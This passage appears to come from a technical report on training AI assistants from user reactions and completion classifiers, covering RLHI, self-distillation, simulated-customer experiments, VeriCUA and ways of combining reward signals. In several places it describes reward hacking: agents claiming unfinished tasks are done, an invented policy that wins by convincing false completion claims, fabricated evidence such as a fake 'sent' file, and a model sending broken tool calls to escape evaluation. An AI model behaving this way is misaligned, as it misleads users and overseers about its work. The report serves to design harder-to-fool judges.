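The users' feedback accounts for about 6 of the 19.5 points gained on real conversations, and for about one point or less on the two standard benchmarks. The filters matter more. RLHI with rewrites raised the win rate on real conversations by more than 20 points with them and by only 2.5 without them. Much of the separation of useful reactions from harmful or confused ones seems to come from the filters' reward model, which the team took from earlier work.

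Jin and colleagues also report that the method raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. In this test, a simulated user pointed out the mistaken step in a maths solution. Human annotators had already marked the errors, so the experiment does not cover users who complain about a correct answer.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) describes a way to learn from a user's next message without labels, rewrites or reward models. In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants a YES or NO answer. The assistant replies, "YES, water is wet." and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." Most models can fix the reply after reading the objection, and the method uses this ability to find which words of the original reply were at fault.

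They show the model the original request together with the user's later message, and compute how likely it would now be to write each token of its original reply. The reward for token *i* is

*A*ᵢ = log π(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, *o*) − log π(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)

where *y*ᵢ is the token, *x*ᵢ is the conversation plus the part of the reply before that token, and *o* is the user's next message. Suppose the model gave "YES" a probability of 0.80 at first and 0.90 after reading the objection. The reward is log(0.90/0.80), or about +0.12. If the probability of the comma that begins the unwanted explanation falls from 0.60 to 0.05, its reward is about −2.48. Training keeps the "YES" and discourages the rest. The method is a form of *self-distillation*, because the model with the extra information teaches the same model without it.

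The method doesn't need a separate category for changes of subject. When a user asked for an email and then for 27 × 4, the second message hardly changed the probabilities of the words in the email, so the rewards were close to zero. Some unrelated messages produced slightly positive rewards, so the method occasionally counts a new topic as weak approval.

The researchers trained four models on about 14,000 WildFeedback conversations. Qwen3-8B improved on all five tests. Its score rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 14.0 to 15.5 on a set of hard mathematics and coding prompts. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 but lost 1.2 on the hard prompts. When the researchers replaced WildFeedback with a random sample of WildChat, Qwen3-8B gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and lost 0.6 on the hard prompts.

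Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, the reward reflects how much the user values the reply, so it measures satisfaction rather than whether the task was resolved. If a user wrongly insists that a correct answer is false, the model may back down after reading the message, and training would then discourage the correct answer. The researchers acknowledge that the method can't by itself distinguish helpful feedback from attempts to steer the model towards bad behaviour.

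### Why harder questions didn't benefit

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, got less encouraging results. They took requests whose first answers had drawn complaints, then had GPT-4o-mini write new answers, either from the request alone or from the request, the first answer and the complaint. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on the new answers. The table gives their results with conversations from WildChat. MT-Bench has 80 short questions written by people, and WildBench has longer, more complex requests from real users.

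| Trained on | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random requests, new answers | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests that drew complaints, answered without the complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Requests that drew complaints, answered with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

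Seeing the complaint led to better training data for the short questions and worse data for the long ones. Vicuna ended below its original WildBench score. With conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, the complaints again lowered both models' WildBench scores, but they raised only Vicuna's MT-Bench score.

Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations. Training a model on examples of past failures may help it with easy tasks but not hard ones. Or the result may depend on how much the request specifies. When users complain, they often reveal a preference they left out of their first message, so a model trained to satisfy it in advance learns to guess what users want but haven't said. Guessing can help with a short, vague question, but WildBench requests tend to spell out what the user wants, and a model that adds assumptions follows those requests less closely.

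Another of their experiments supports the second explanation. A reward model compared the two kinds of new answer to LMSYS requests. It scored the answer written with the complaint higher 48% of the time when given both the request and the complaint, but only 19% of the time when given the request alone. The answer written with the complaint was therefore usually worse for someone who had asked only the first question. For example, an accountant who asks how to stop a spreadsheet from creating dates may not have any damaged cells to repair.

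The gap between this study and the more positive ones is also smaller than it looks. Jin and colleagues' control shows that feedback added little on standard benchmarks, and Kleine Buening and colleagues' gains on hard prompts were small or negative. The methods also differ, since RLHI filters its rewrites and trains against the rejected reply, whereas Liu and colleagues only trained their models to imitate the new answers. No experiment changed these factors one at a time, so the explanations are still plausible guesses.

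A developer who rewards every answer that users praise would reward some that comply with improper requests. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average. When they read these requests, they saw that users tend to praise a model for not refusing an improper one.

### A model retrained every night

All of these experiments train on a fixed set of old conversations. When an assistant keeps learning from new reactions, as Cursor's Composer does, errors in interpreting them can compound. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied this over 127 runs lasting from six days to a year.

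In most runs, a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, shopped for simulated customers in WebShop, an artificial online shop. It attempted 30 purchases a day, and a simulated user reacted to each one. A judge then chose which attempts to learn from, and overnight training made the model more likely to repeat them. In the WebShop runs, the model could retry rejected attempts unless the judge was the true outcome. Its exam score, from 0 to 100, was based on 50 tasks it never trained on.

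The first experiment compared four judges and a control without learning.

| Judge | How it decides | Average exam score after 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | WebShop's own score for the purchase | 63 |
| Stated verdict | A fixed rule applied to the user's reaction, which it never misreads | 42 |
| Self | The model reviews its own attempt | 27 |
| Self with feedback | The same, but the model also sees the user's words | 23 |
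| None | The model never learns | 14 |

The two self-judging versions improved quickly for a week and then lost most of their gains. Kongsilp ran the version with feedback for a year, and it never recovered. Its five runs peaked at an average of 52 around the sixth day and ended the year at 5, while a run judged by the true outcome ended at 61.

The fifth judge was a separate model that reads the user's reaction and never sees the attempt itself. Its weights stay fixed, so the shopping model's training can't change the judge. It can call a reaction a success, a failure or unclear, and the shopping model learns nothing from unclear ones. Kongsilp built three versions:

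- **The first** learned from 45,514 reactions, most of them from one dataset with satisfaction labels.
- **The second** learned from labels by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and its examples included invented reactions that were sarcastic or politely unhappy.
- **The third** first asks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and only then whether the verdict is good.

The first version worked well enough as long as the simulated user reacted plainly, with one fixed kind of sentence for each outcome. It accepted at most seven attempts per run, but the average score after 14 days was 40, and four of the five runs ended between 34 and 59.

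### Thanks for trying

For the next experiment, Kongsilp made the users more realistic. Some now gave up politely, answered vaguely or moved on without comment. One asked for men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60. The model bought nothing, but the user wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The second reader gave this its highest score with 92% confidence, and the failed attempt became a lesson.

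On the first night, three of the five runs trained on between one and three such give-ups. By the next day their exam scores had fallen to between 0 and 3, and they never recovered. The other two runs reached 55 and 57. In WebShop, a collapse mostly means that the model stops buying anything. The model completed a purchase on 19% of exam tasks before training and on 99% after 14 days of learning from true outcomes, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before. Training had mainly taught it to finish the purchase, and learning from an attempt that ends without one teaches it not to.

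Kongsilp then ran the second and third readers on the same 2,622 recorded reactions. The second reader classified 15.8% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, while the third classified only 1.0% that way. This improvement isn't fully independent evidence, because Kongsilp designed the third reader after seeing the collapse, and its labelling guide included an example almost identical to the loafers message. The third reader was also stricter about real approval and identified 59% of plain acceptances, compared with 70% for the second.

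With the third reader, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the 63 scored by runs that learned from true outcomes. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single give-up on the first night. The other four then fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60. Only 2% to 10% of their lessons were failed attempts, so bad lessons don't obviously explain the decline. They learned from about two attempts a day, compared with at least 20 in the true-outcome runs. Having so few lessons may be the cause, but Kongsilp didn't test a true-outcome judge limited to two lessons a day.

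Even Qwen3-32B, which is more than 50 times the size of the models trained on its labels, mistook for approval about half of the politely unhappy and sarcastic reactions it had written itself.

### The same reader at two success rates

A reader can keep the same accuracy while its lessons get worse, because the share of correct lessons also depends on how often the assistant succeeds. If a fraction *p* of attempts succeed, and the reader accepts a fraction *s* of the successes and *f* of the failures, the share of correct lessons is

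*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose the reader accepts 50% of successes and 3% of failures. The table applies these rates to 1,000 attempts.

| | 30% of attempts succeed | 5% of attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted | 150 of 300 | 25 of 50 |
| Failures accepted | 21 of 700 | 28.5 of 950 |
| Correct lessons | 88% | 47% |

At the lower success rate, most of the lessons are failures, even though the reader rejects 97% of failures. To bring the share of correct lessons back to 88%, the developer would have to cut the false-accept rate from 3% to about 0.4%.

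Bad lessons can lower the success rate, which makes the next night's lessons even worse. At a success rate of 1%, only 14% of the same reader's lessons would be correct. A reader that tests well on a capable assistant may therefore be unsafe for a weaker one, or for the same assistant on a harder kind of task.

A related pattern appears across 97 fourteen-day WebShop runs by Kongsilp, where runs with a higher share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81). The correlation is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed can produce only failed attempts. It is also strengthened by the runs judged by the true outcome, which all had high scores and no failed attempts among their lessons. Without those runs, the correlation is −0.61.

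The first night gives cleaner evidence because all the runs start from about the same level. Of the 20 runs that used a reader of reactions, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended with scores between 0 and 3. Of the other thirteen, one never accepted a lesson and ended at 6, and the rest ended at 28 or higher.

### Customers who can't see the result

The WebShop users always knew whether the purchase was right. Kongsilp's last experiment used τ²-bench, where the simulated customer sees the conversation but not the company's database. One customer asked the assistant to cancel all their upcoming flights. The assistant didn't complete the task, but the customer replied "C'est parfait" and thanked it. The third reader correctly judged the approval to be sincere and accepted the conversation as a lesson.

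Only 20% of the conversations it accepted were successes. In the rest, the customer thanked the assistant even though it had failed. Interpreting the customer's messages more accurately wouldn't fix this, because they contain no information about what happened in the database.

The error also depended on the kind of task. In conversations recorded before any training, the reader accepted 50% of the successes and 6% of the failures at the online shop. For the airline, it accepted 6% of the successes and 30% of the failures, so thanks were a sign of failure. Airline tasks that call for a refusal may explain part of this, because a customer is more likely to thank an assistant that claims to have issued a forbidden refund than one that explains why it can't.

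After 30 days of learning from these reactions, the larger of two models, Qwen3-1.7B, had fallen from 23% to 4% on the exam. It also fell when it learned only from true successes, from 23% to 13%, and with three runs for each judge, the difference between 4% and 13% isn't statistically significant. About three quarters of the true successes came from the airline, where the model improved slightly, while its score on telecoms tasks, which it never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. The clearest contrast was on the airline tasks, where the model ended at 35% with true outcomes and 2% with customers' reactions. The smaller model accepted about two conversations a day and changed less, finishing at 15% with reactions and 13% with true outcomes.

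All of this evidence comes from a single author, who used software to simulate every user and tested models far smaller than commercial assistants. Larger models may not collapse after one bad lesson, and real customers may be more or less polite than simulated ones. But whatever the model's size, customers can't always see whether the task was done. Someone who says thanks after checking the new seat in the airline's app knows more than someone who has only the assistant's word for it. A developer who records whether each customer could have checked the result can give the first customer's thanks more weight and look up the second customer's booking in the database.

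## Completion classifiers: models that judge whether the task is done

The customer who thanked the assistant for cancelling flights couldn't see the airline's database, so the thanks could not have revealed the failure. A *completion classifier* is a model that judges the task instead of the user's reaction. It reads the conversation, and sometimes the records of what the assistant did, and decides whether the assistant did what the user wanted. Developers use completion classifiers when a program can't check the result or nobody has written one. The verdict is still a proxy, and its quality depends heavily on what evidence the classifier has access to.

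### Building the judge

For the request "cancel all my upcoming flights", a developer could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the user's goal, including any changes during the conversation. Here it covers every future flight and no past ones.
2. List what would count as done. Each future booking should show as cancelled, and the assistant should have told the customer about any it couldn't cancel.
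3. Collect evidence for each item from the conversation, the tool records and, if possible, the bookings themselves.
4. Have people label a sample of conversations, with two people on each so that the developer can see how often they disagree.
5. Train a small model on some of the labels, or write instructions for a large one, and compare its verdicts with the labels held back.
6. If the judge produces a score, choose the threshold above which a task counts as done.
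7. Let the judge answer "cannot tell" when the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

The list of criteria in the second step causes many of the errors. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, a judge for agents that operate websites. Over 32 experiments in three weeks, its agreement with people rose from near zero to κ ≈ 0.7, and the researchers estimate that better lists of criteria produced about half of the gain. When a language model writes the list, it tends to add requirements the user never stated, or overlapping ones that deduct points several times for a single mistake. If the same model call also scores the run, it adapts the criteria to what the agent did. The Universal Verifier therefore writes the list from the request alone, before it looks at the run.

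The judge then gives two scores. The *outcome* score is 1 if a reasonable user would consider the task done, and 0 otherwise. The *process* score is the share of points the agent earned for carrying out the steps well. An agent that finds the right product but has no password to log in can get full marks for process even though the user didn't get the product. Only the outcome score measures whether the task was resolved. The process score avoids penalising an agent when goods are sold out, but a developer who uses it as a reward relies on the judge to distinguish real obstacles from ones the agent could have got round.

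### What the judge can inspect

A judge that sees only the conversation can tell when the assistant forgot one of two requests or answered a different question, but not whether a claim such as "your flights are cancelled" is true. The tool records show whether the assistant called the cancellation function and what the function returned, and the booking record shows what happened to the flights.

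*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such inspection helps when agents operate phones and desktop computers. Its judge starts after the agent has finished. It explores the machine to learn where each application keeps its data, writes a list of requirements, and checks them by taking screenshots or by reading files and databases. Every finding must cite a check the judge ran. The judge can use the agent's message that it has finished to decide where to look, but can't mark a requirement as met on that message alone. The judge abstains if the evidence doesn't settle whether a requirement was met and doesn't show that the agent failed another.

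Sun and colleagues compared this judge with two simpler ones built on the same language model. One looked at screenshots in a single pass. The other wrote a program to inspect the machine and ran it once.

| Judge | Failures accepted, phone | Failures accepted, desktop | Successes accepted, desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | 15.4% | 27.9% | 75.0% |
| Generated program | 16.9% | 25.9% | 78.1% |
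| VeriCUA | 7.7% | 13.9% | 71.3% |

The generated program had access to the machine but still accepted about as many failures as the screenshot judge, probably in part because a program can check a file or setting that doesn't show whether the task is done. VeriCUA accepted roughly half as many failures, partly because it gave no verdict on 22% of the desktop tasks. The table counts those as rejections, which also helps explain why VeriCUA accepted fewer successes than the others. When it did give a verdict, it was right 88.7% of the time.

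"Right" here means agreeing with the test scripts of OSWorld, the benchmark that supplied the desktop tasks, and such scripts also make mistakes. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reports an audit of a revised version, OSWorld-Verified. The researchers examined every run that the scripts passed and found no false accepts. But two annotators found 37 and 35 runs that the scripts wrongly rejected, mostly because the agent took another valid route or the task description was ambiguous. Some of the runs that VeriCUA accepted but the scripts rejected may therefore have been successes.

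### A telephone system that asked when it was unsure

A developer can also get evidence by asking the user, but a question after every conversation is a nuisance. Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, found a way to ask less often. Their system gave callers information about some 150 restaurants in Cambridge. It learned its policy and a predictor of success at the same time, starting with no labelled calls, and the reward was the usual 20 points for success minus one per turn. After each call, the system judged success in four steps:

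1. It described every turn with 74 numbers, covering what the caller seemed to want, how the system replied and how far into the call the turn came.
2. A neural network, which had learned from 8,565 earlier calls without using any success labels, compressed the whole call into 64 numbers. Calls of different lengths then had descriptions of the same size.
3. The predictor, a *Gaussian process*, compared this description with those of the calls it already had labels for, and estimated the chance of success.
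4. If the estimate lay between 0.15 and 0.85, the system asked, "Did you find all the information you were looking for?" The answer determined the reward and became a new labelled example. Otherwise the predictor's verdict determined the reward.

The estimate in the third step is

p = Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²))

where μ is the predictor's raw score for the call, σ² is its uncertainty about that score, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose two calls both have a raw score of 1.5. If the predictor has labels for many similar calls and σ² is 0.2, then p is about 0.91 and the system doesn't ask. If the call is unlike any it has labels for and σ² is 3, p is about 0.77 and it does. The system began by asking after every call and narrowed the range over the first 50.

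Su and colleagues trained three policies for 850 calls each. In those 2,550 calls the system asked 454 questions, about 150 per policy and 82% fewer than if it had asked on every call. The policies did at least as well as those from a system that asked every caller. Between the 400th and 500th calls, 91.7% of callers reported success, compared with 90.7% for the other system. Between the 500th and 850th, the figures were 90.9% and 87.1%, a statistically significant difference. The researchers attribute this to their predictor, which accounts for careless answers, while the other system treated every answer as accurate.

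Nearly all of the predictor's errors were failed calls that it judged successful. Of the 2,096 calls where it relied on its own verdict, callers rated 204 as failures, and it recognised only 52% of those. It was right 95% of the time overall, but a predictor that always answered "success" would have been right 90% of the time. Because it was confident about the roughly 98 failures it missed, the rule for asking callers when it was unsure never applied to them. Asking a few callers at random would have exposed some of these errors.

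The data has two further weaknesses. The callers were paid to carry out set tasks, and they often reported success after forgetting to ask for something, such as the restaurant's address. Call length was also one of the most prominent features in the compressed descriptions, and successful calls averaged fewer than ten turns. A predictor trained on such data could learn to treat short calls as successful, and would then count the traveller's two-turn refund session as a success.

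### Judges that measure and judges that train

Assistant companies now run automated judges over large samples of conversations. OpenAI applied one to about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. It labels each interaction good, bad or unknown based on the satisfaction expressed in the user's next message, so it is closer to models that classify user reactions than to a completion classifier. Good interactions were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025.

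That trend depends on a weak classifier. On 149 public conversations, its agreement with the annotators' most common label was κ = 0.14, and the annotators agreed with one another only slightly more, at 0.20. The annotators saw the user's messages but not the assistant's replies. OpenAI also compared the classifier's labels with about 60,000 thumbs ratings. After a thumbs-up, the next message was 9.5 times more likely to be labelled good than bad, but after a thumbs-down, good and bad were about equally likely. The classifier therefore recognises satisfied users much better than dissatisfied ones.

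In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's model, Claude, judge whether it had succeeded at the task in a million chats and a million records from businesses that connect to Claude through its programming interface (API), all from November 2025. Claude judged 67% of the chats and 49% of the API records successful. Appel and colleagues suggest that chats may succeed more often because people can clarify and correct as they go. But the evidence also differed, because Claude read whole chats but only single request–reply pairs from the API. A pair taken from the middle of a longer job may show just one step of it.

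To validate the chat measure, the team compared Claude's verdicts with a human researcher's on a small set of chats whose users had sent feedback. For API records, they used internal and synthetic data. A simple question about success matched the human ratings better than an elaborate one. The team calls the measures directionally accurate and warns against treating them as exact.

In a March 2026 report on learning curves, Anthropic (2026) used these verdicts and found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. The gap was about 3 points when comparing the same kinds of task and 4 with the full set of controls. If the judge accepts 90% of successes and 10% of failures in both groups, a true gap of 5 points would appear as 4. But if experienced users' failures look more like successes, perhaps because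 those users complain less, the judge could create part of the gap.

Conversations are also becoming less informative. In a June report, Anthropic (2026) notes that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI. In the chat product and its office-work counterpart, Cowork, the median conversation that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median session that produces one contains a single human message. A classifier judging that session has to assess the article itself, because the transcript contains no corrections or thanks from the user.

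Research groups have reported higher agreement for narrower judges. *Mind the Goal* (2025) uses a group of language models to split chatbot dialogues into goals and judge each goal. *ToolTurns* (2026) judges dialogues in which an agent uses tools and the user asks follow-up questions. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) gives the judge a written list of subgoals. *SCALECUA* (2026) uses generated programs to check the final state of a computer and rewards an agent based on the results.

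| Judge | What it sees | Agreement with people | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT interaction quality | User's messages, including the next one | κ = 0.14 | Measures |
| Claude's task success (Appel and colleagues) | Whole chat, or one request and reply | "Directionally accurate" | Measures |
| *Mind the Goal* | Chatbot dialogue | About 75% of cases | Measures |
| *ToolTurns* | Dialogue with tool use | κ = 0.68 | Measures |
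| *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* | Agent's run and a list of subgoals | κ = 0.84 to 0.92 | Measures |
| *SCALECUA* | Final files and settings | 82.5% of 160 examples | Trains |

The agreement figures can't be compared directly because the papers count agreement differently. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* counts every case that people found ambiguous as agreement with the judge, which raises the judge's score. *Mind the Goal* counts a case as agreement only if people accept three separate labels, including the cause of any failure, which lowers the score.

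*ToolTurns* also shows why a judge should be asked about completion specifically. The researchers had dialogues scored for quality as well, and those scores ranked the agents quite differently from completion (rank correlation 0.23). A developer who chose the agent with the best conversational manner could easily have chosen one that completed fewer dialogues. Every agent completed less than 40% of its dialogues.

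### Two policies and one judge

A judge accurate enough to measure an assistant can still be a bad reward. Suppose policy A solves 60% of tasks and policy B solves 55%. The judge accepts 90% of both policies' successes, but it accepts 10% of A's failures and 30% of B's, because B claims success convincingly whether or not it has finished. B therefore earns more reward, with 63% of its attempts accepted compared with 58% of A's.

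| Per 100 tasks | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 60 | 55 |
| Successes accepted | 54 | 49.5 |
| Failures accepted | 4 | 13.5 |
| Judge's score | 58% | 63% |
| Verdicts that are correct | 90% | 81% |

The developer would release B, or train towards it, and users would have fewer tasks solved. If the judge had accepted 10% of B's failures too, B would have scored 54% and A would have won. When the judge's error rates are the same for every policy, the measured differences between policies shrink but their order stays the same, as long as the judge accepts successes more often than failures. Here, the order reverses once the judge accepts more than about 19% of B's failures. A developer who validated the judge only on A's conversations would have measured 90% accuracy and had no warning of the reversal.

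Training looks for such differences. If *p* is the share of tasks solved, *s* the share of successes accepted and *f* the share of failures accepted, the score is

*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*

If the classifier accepts 90% of solved tasks (*s*) and 10% of unsolved ones (*f*), solving one more task in a hundred adds 0.8 points to the score. Raising *f* by one percentage point adds 1 − *p* points, where *p* is the share of tasks the policy solves. That is 0.4 points for a policy that solves 60% of tasks and 0.8 points for one that solves 20%. On the harder tasks, a policy can therefore gain as much by making unsolved tasks look finished as by solving more of them, and making them look finished may be easier.

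The best threshold also depends on what the classifier is used for. Suppose a stricter threshold accepts 70% of A's successes and 2% of its failures. A's score falls to about 43%, a poor estimate of the true 60%. But only 2% of the accepted runs are failures, compared with 7% at the old threshold, so the policy learns from better examples. The stricter threshold helps less if B's confident endings also push its failures above it.

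The accuracy of published judges has varied from one set of runs to another. According to Rosset and colleagues, the judge released with WebVoyager, a web agent, originally agreed with people on 85.3% of cases from 300 tasks (κ = 0.70), which matched the level of agreement among people. On the runs Rosset and colleagues collected, it marked at least 45% of failed runs as successes. A developer who relied on the first figure would have badly misjudged the judge's reliability on the second set. The cause of the difference is unclear because the tasks, the agents and the model behind the judge all changed.

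As with models that read users' reactions, when tasks are harder, a larger share of the runs a judge accepts are failures. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the screenshot judge accepted similar shares of failed runs in scientific software (25%) and on ordinary desktop tasks (28%). But 57% of the scientific runs it accepted were failures, compared with 32% of the desktop runs, because the agent succeeded only about half as often on the scientific tasks (24% versus 44%, inferred from the published rates).

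### Work announced as finished

Policy B is invented, but real agents also claim success they haven't achieved. Sun and colleagues describe agents that report completion after doing only part of the job, and runs that look successful although the edits were never saved. Rosset and colleagues list claims of success without evidence among avoidable failures. Neither description covers how often a typical user encounters such a claim.

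The designs of the older web judges suggest that these claims matter. WebVoyager's judge reads the agent's final answer but not its actions. WebJudge reads the actions but not the final answer, because its designers wanted to avoid trusting invented answers. In Rosset and colleagues' comparison, WebJudge accepted at least 22% of failures as successes, and WebVoyager's judge accepted at least 45%. The two judges also select screenshots differently and use different models, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from reading the final answer.

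In two of the earlier examples, the policy learned to exploit a flawed judge. The simulated users in the experiment by Williams, Carroll and colleagues saw only the conversation and rewarded false claims about bookings. Ant International's reward model gave credit for agreeing with merchants' mistakes. Neither experiment shows how quickly a policy would learn to exploit a judge that inspects the result.

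### Making the judge harder to fool

The most direct remedy is to stop relying on the assistant's own account of its work. The Universal Verifier scores each run with and without the screenshots to expose discrepancies, and gives the screenshots precedence over the agent's claims. It accepts 1% to 8% of failed runs. Rosset and colleagues credit the design as a whole, though their judge also ran on GPT-5.2, a newer model than those used by the two judges it replaced. VeriCUA's smaller but substantial improvement is easier to attribute to the method, since all three judges in that comparison used the same model.

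A judge that requires a record as evidence of completion will reject a correct explanation of a refund rule, because the explanation leaves nothing in a database. Training may then favour replies that produce something checkable, such as an unwanted document. An agent can also fabricate evidence. If the task is to email a report, the agent could write a file named "sent" without sending anything, so the judge should check the outbox.

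*Hidden checks* are tests whose results never enter the reward. The developer might compare a random sample of flight changes with the booking records after each round of training. In the invented case, the judge's score would rise from 58% to 63% while the checked success rate fell from 60% to 55%, which would reveal the problem. The sample has to be large, because the margin of error on that five-point fall is about ten points with 200 checked conversations per policy and about three with 2,000. The developer can also use the checked conversations to correct the judge's average score. But if the developer keeps choosing the version that does best on the hidden check, the check gradually becomes another target.

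Once a check finds false accepts, the developer can *retrain the judge* on them. In 200 of B's conversations, people would find about 27 failures that the judge had accepted, enough to train it to recognize B's convincing endings. This repairs the judge for B, but the next policy will be trained with the repaired judge and may exploit a different weakness, so the developer needs new labels after every substantial change. Kongsilp's redesigned system for reading user reactions made far fewer false accepts, yet one model trained with it still collapsed.

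Some of the relabelling could be automated. Rosset and colleagues had an AI research agent design a judge from scratch, and it reached about 70% of the expert's quality in 5% of the time the expert took. When the agent started from the expert's best version, it improved that version. This suggests machines can help tune a sound judge, but people still had to supply the labels that the judge was meant to match in both cases.

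*Several judges* help if they make different mistakes. Imagine three judges, each with the error rates above, whose mistakes are independent. Even then, a majority vote doesn't rescue the comparison:

| Rule | Policy A's score | Policy B's score |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 58% | 63% |
| Two of three must accept | 59% | 63% |
| All three must accept | 44% | 41% |

Requiring all three judges to agree restores the correct order but rejects more than a quarter of the successes. If the same confident sentence misleads all three judges, their errors aren't independent, and even a unanimous vote accepts close to 30% of B's failures. Running one judge several times and taking a vote, as the Universal Verifier and *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* do, mainly removes random variation. Sun and colleagues found that, for the same number of passes, adding visual evidence improved agreement more than repeating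 an identical check. Pairing a judge that reads the database with one that reads the conversation is therefore better than using two copies of either.

If a classifier can *abstain*, the developer has to decide how to reward a "cannot tell" verdict. If it is scored as a failure, the assistant loses reward for honest work that is hard to verify. If the developer drops these cases from training, the assistant can gain by making its likely failures impossible to judge, much as Cursor's Composer learned to send broken tool calls when the company discarded them. VeriCUA abstains to avoid creating unsupported labels. That is sensible for a fixed set of runs, but Sun and colleagues did not test it on an agent trained on its verdicts.

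Abstention is safer when it triggers a better check. The system can query the booking record, pass the case to a person, or ask the user, as Su and colleagues' system did. It then withholds the reward until it has the result. The developer should also watch the abstention rate for each new policy, because a rise may mean the assistant has learned to leave less evidence.

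## Combining the signals and auditing the result

Each of these signals is missing for many requests and wrong for some. To train on all of an assistant's traffic, a developer has to combine the signals into one reward and decide what to do when one is missing.

### A refund for a broken kettle

Suppose a customer tells an online shop on Monday that a $40 kettle arrived broken, and asks for a refund. The shop's system pays for damaged goods only after it receives a photo. The assistant could handle the request in two ways:

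- **Quick promise.** The assistant calls the refund function, which returns the status "awaiting photo", and tells the customer that the money is on its way. The customer says thanks and leaves. The shop never pays.
- **Photo request.** The assistant asks for a photo. The customer sends one with a complaint about the bother, and writes again on Wednesday to ask when the money will arrive. The shop pays on Friday.

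The developer converts the logs into four signals between 0 and 1 and chooses a weight for each. The last two rows show the reward under two designs.

| | Weight | Quick promise | Photo request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop paid within 7 days | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Judge that reads only the chat | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Customer's last message was positive | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| No further contact within 3 days | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
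| Reward: weighted sum | | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Reward: hierarchy | | 0.09 | 0.95 |

A *weighted sum* multiplies each signal by its weight and adds the results. Here the quick promise scores slightly higher, because the customer's satisfaction and the judge's approval outweigh the missing payment. Raising the payment's weight to 0.42 and shrinking the others in proportion would reverse the order. But a paid refund is guaranteed to score higher than an unpaid one only if the payment has more than half the total weight.

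Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) point out in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* that such weights are hard to choose. Han and colleagues filtered the training data of their reward model for hearts to stop it from penalizing justified refusals. The filtering helped only slightly, so they relied on a separate safety reward to offset the bias, but safety violations still rose.

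According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), blocking an action can work better than penalising it, because an agent can make up for a penalty by earning more reward later. The shop could stop the assistant from announcing a refund until the payment system confirms one.

In a *hierarchy*, the payment record decides whether the attempt succeeded, and the weaker evidence only ranks attempts with the same result. Let *x* be the weighted average of the other three signals, which is 0.95 for the quick promise and 0.25 for the photo request. The reward is

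−0.1 + 0.2*x* if the shop didn't pay

0.9 + 0.2*x* if it did

so no unpaid refund scores above 0.1 and no paid one below 0.9.

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) used a formula of this kind to train models on maths problems. A program checks the final answer, and a reward model scores how good each attempt looks. The researchers first tested both on 750 answers to problems that are hard to check. The best program accepted no wrong answers but only 68% of the correct ones. The reward model, at its most lenient setting, accepted 92% of the correct answers and 46% of the wrong ones.

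A 4-billion-parameter model trained with the hierarchy scored 66.3 on hard-to-check problems, compared with 57.1 when trained with the program alone and 54.6 with the reward model alone. Tao and colleagues also found that simply blending the two scores tended to make training unstable.

When every attempt at a request fails, the program alone would give them all the same score, but the hierarchy gives the highest score to the one that looks best. In maths that may be a nearly correct solution, but in customer service it may be the most convincing false promise. The scores differ by at most 0.2, but a training method that rescales rewards by their spread within each group of attempts would magnify the difference. The shop can avoid this risk by giving every unpaid refund the same score.

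### Before the payment record arrives

On Thursday, the shop hasn't paid in either version. A developer who wants to train that day has to put something in the empty cell:

| Treatment of the missing record | Quick promise | Photo request |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as a success | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Leave it out and rescale the other weights | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| Count it as a failure | 0.57 | 0.15 |

Every choice favours the quick promise. If the hierarchy falls back on the weaker evidence, it gives the same 0.95 and 0.25 as leaving the record out. The hierarchy ranked the two versions correctly only because the developer waited.

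Counting missing records as successes also repeats the error of Fin's assumed resolutions, because the assistant gets the same reward for silence as for a solved problem. Counting them as failures penalises good answers that nobody confirmed and teaches the assistant to press people for confirmation.

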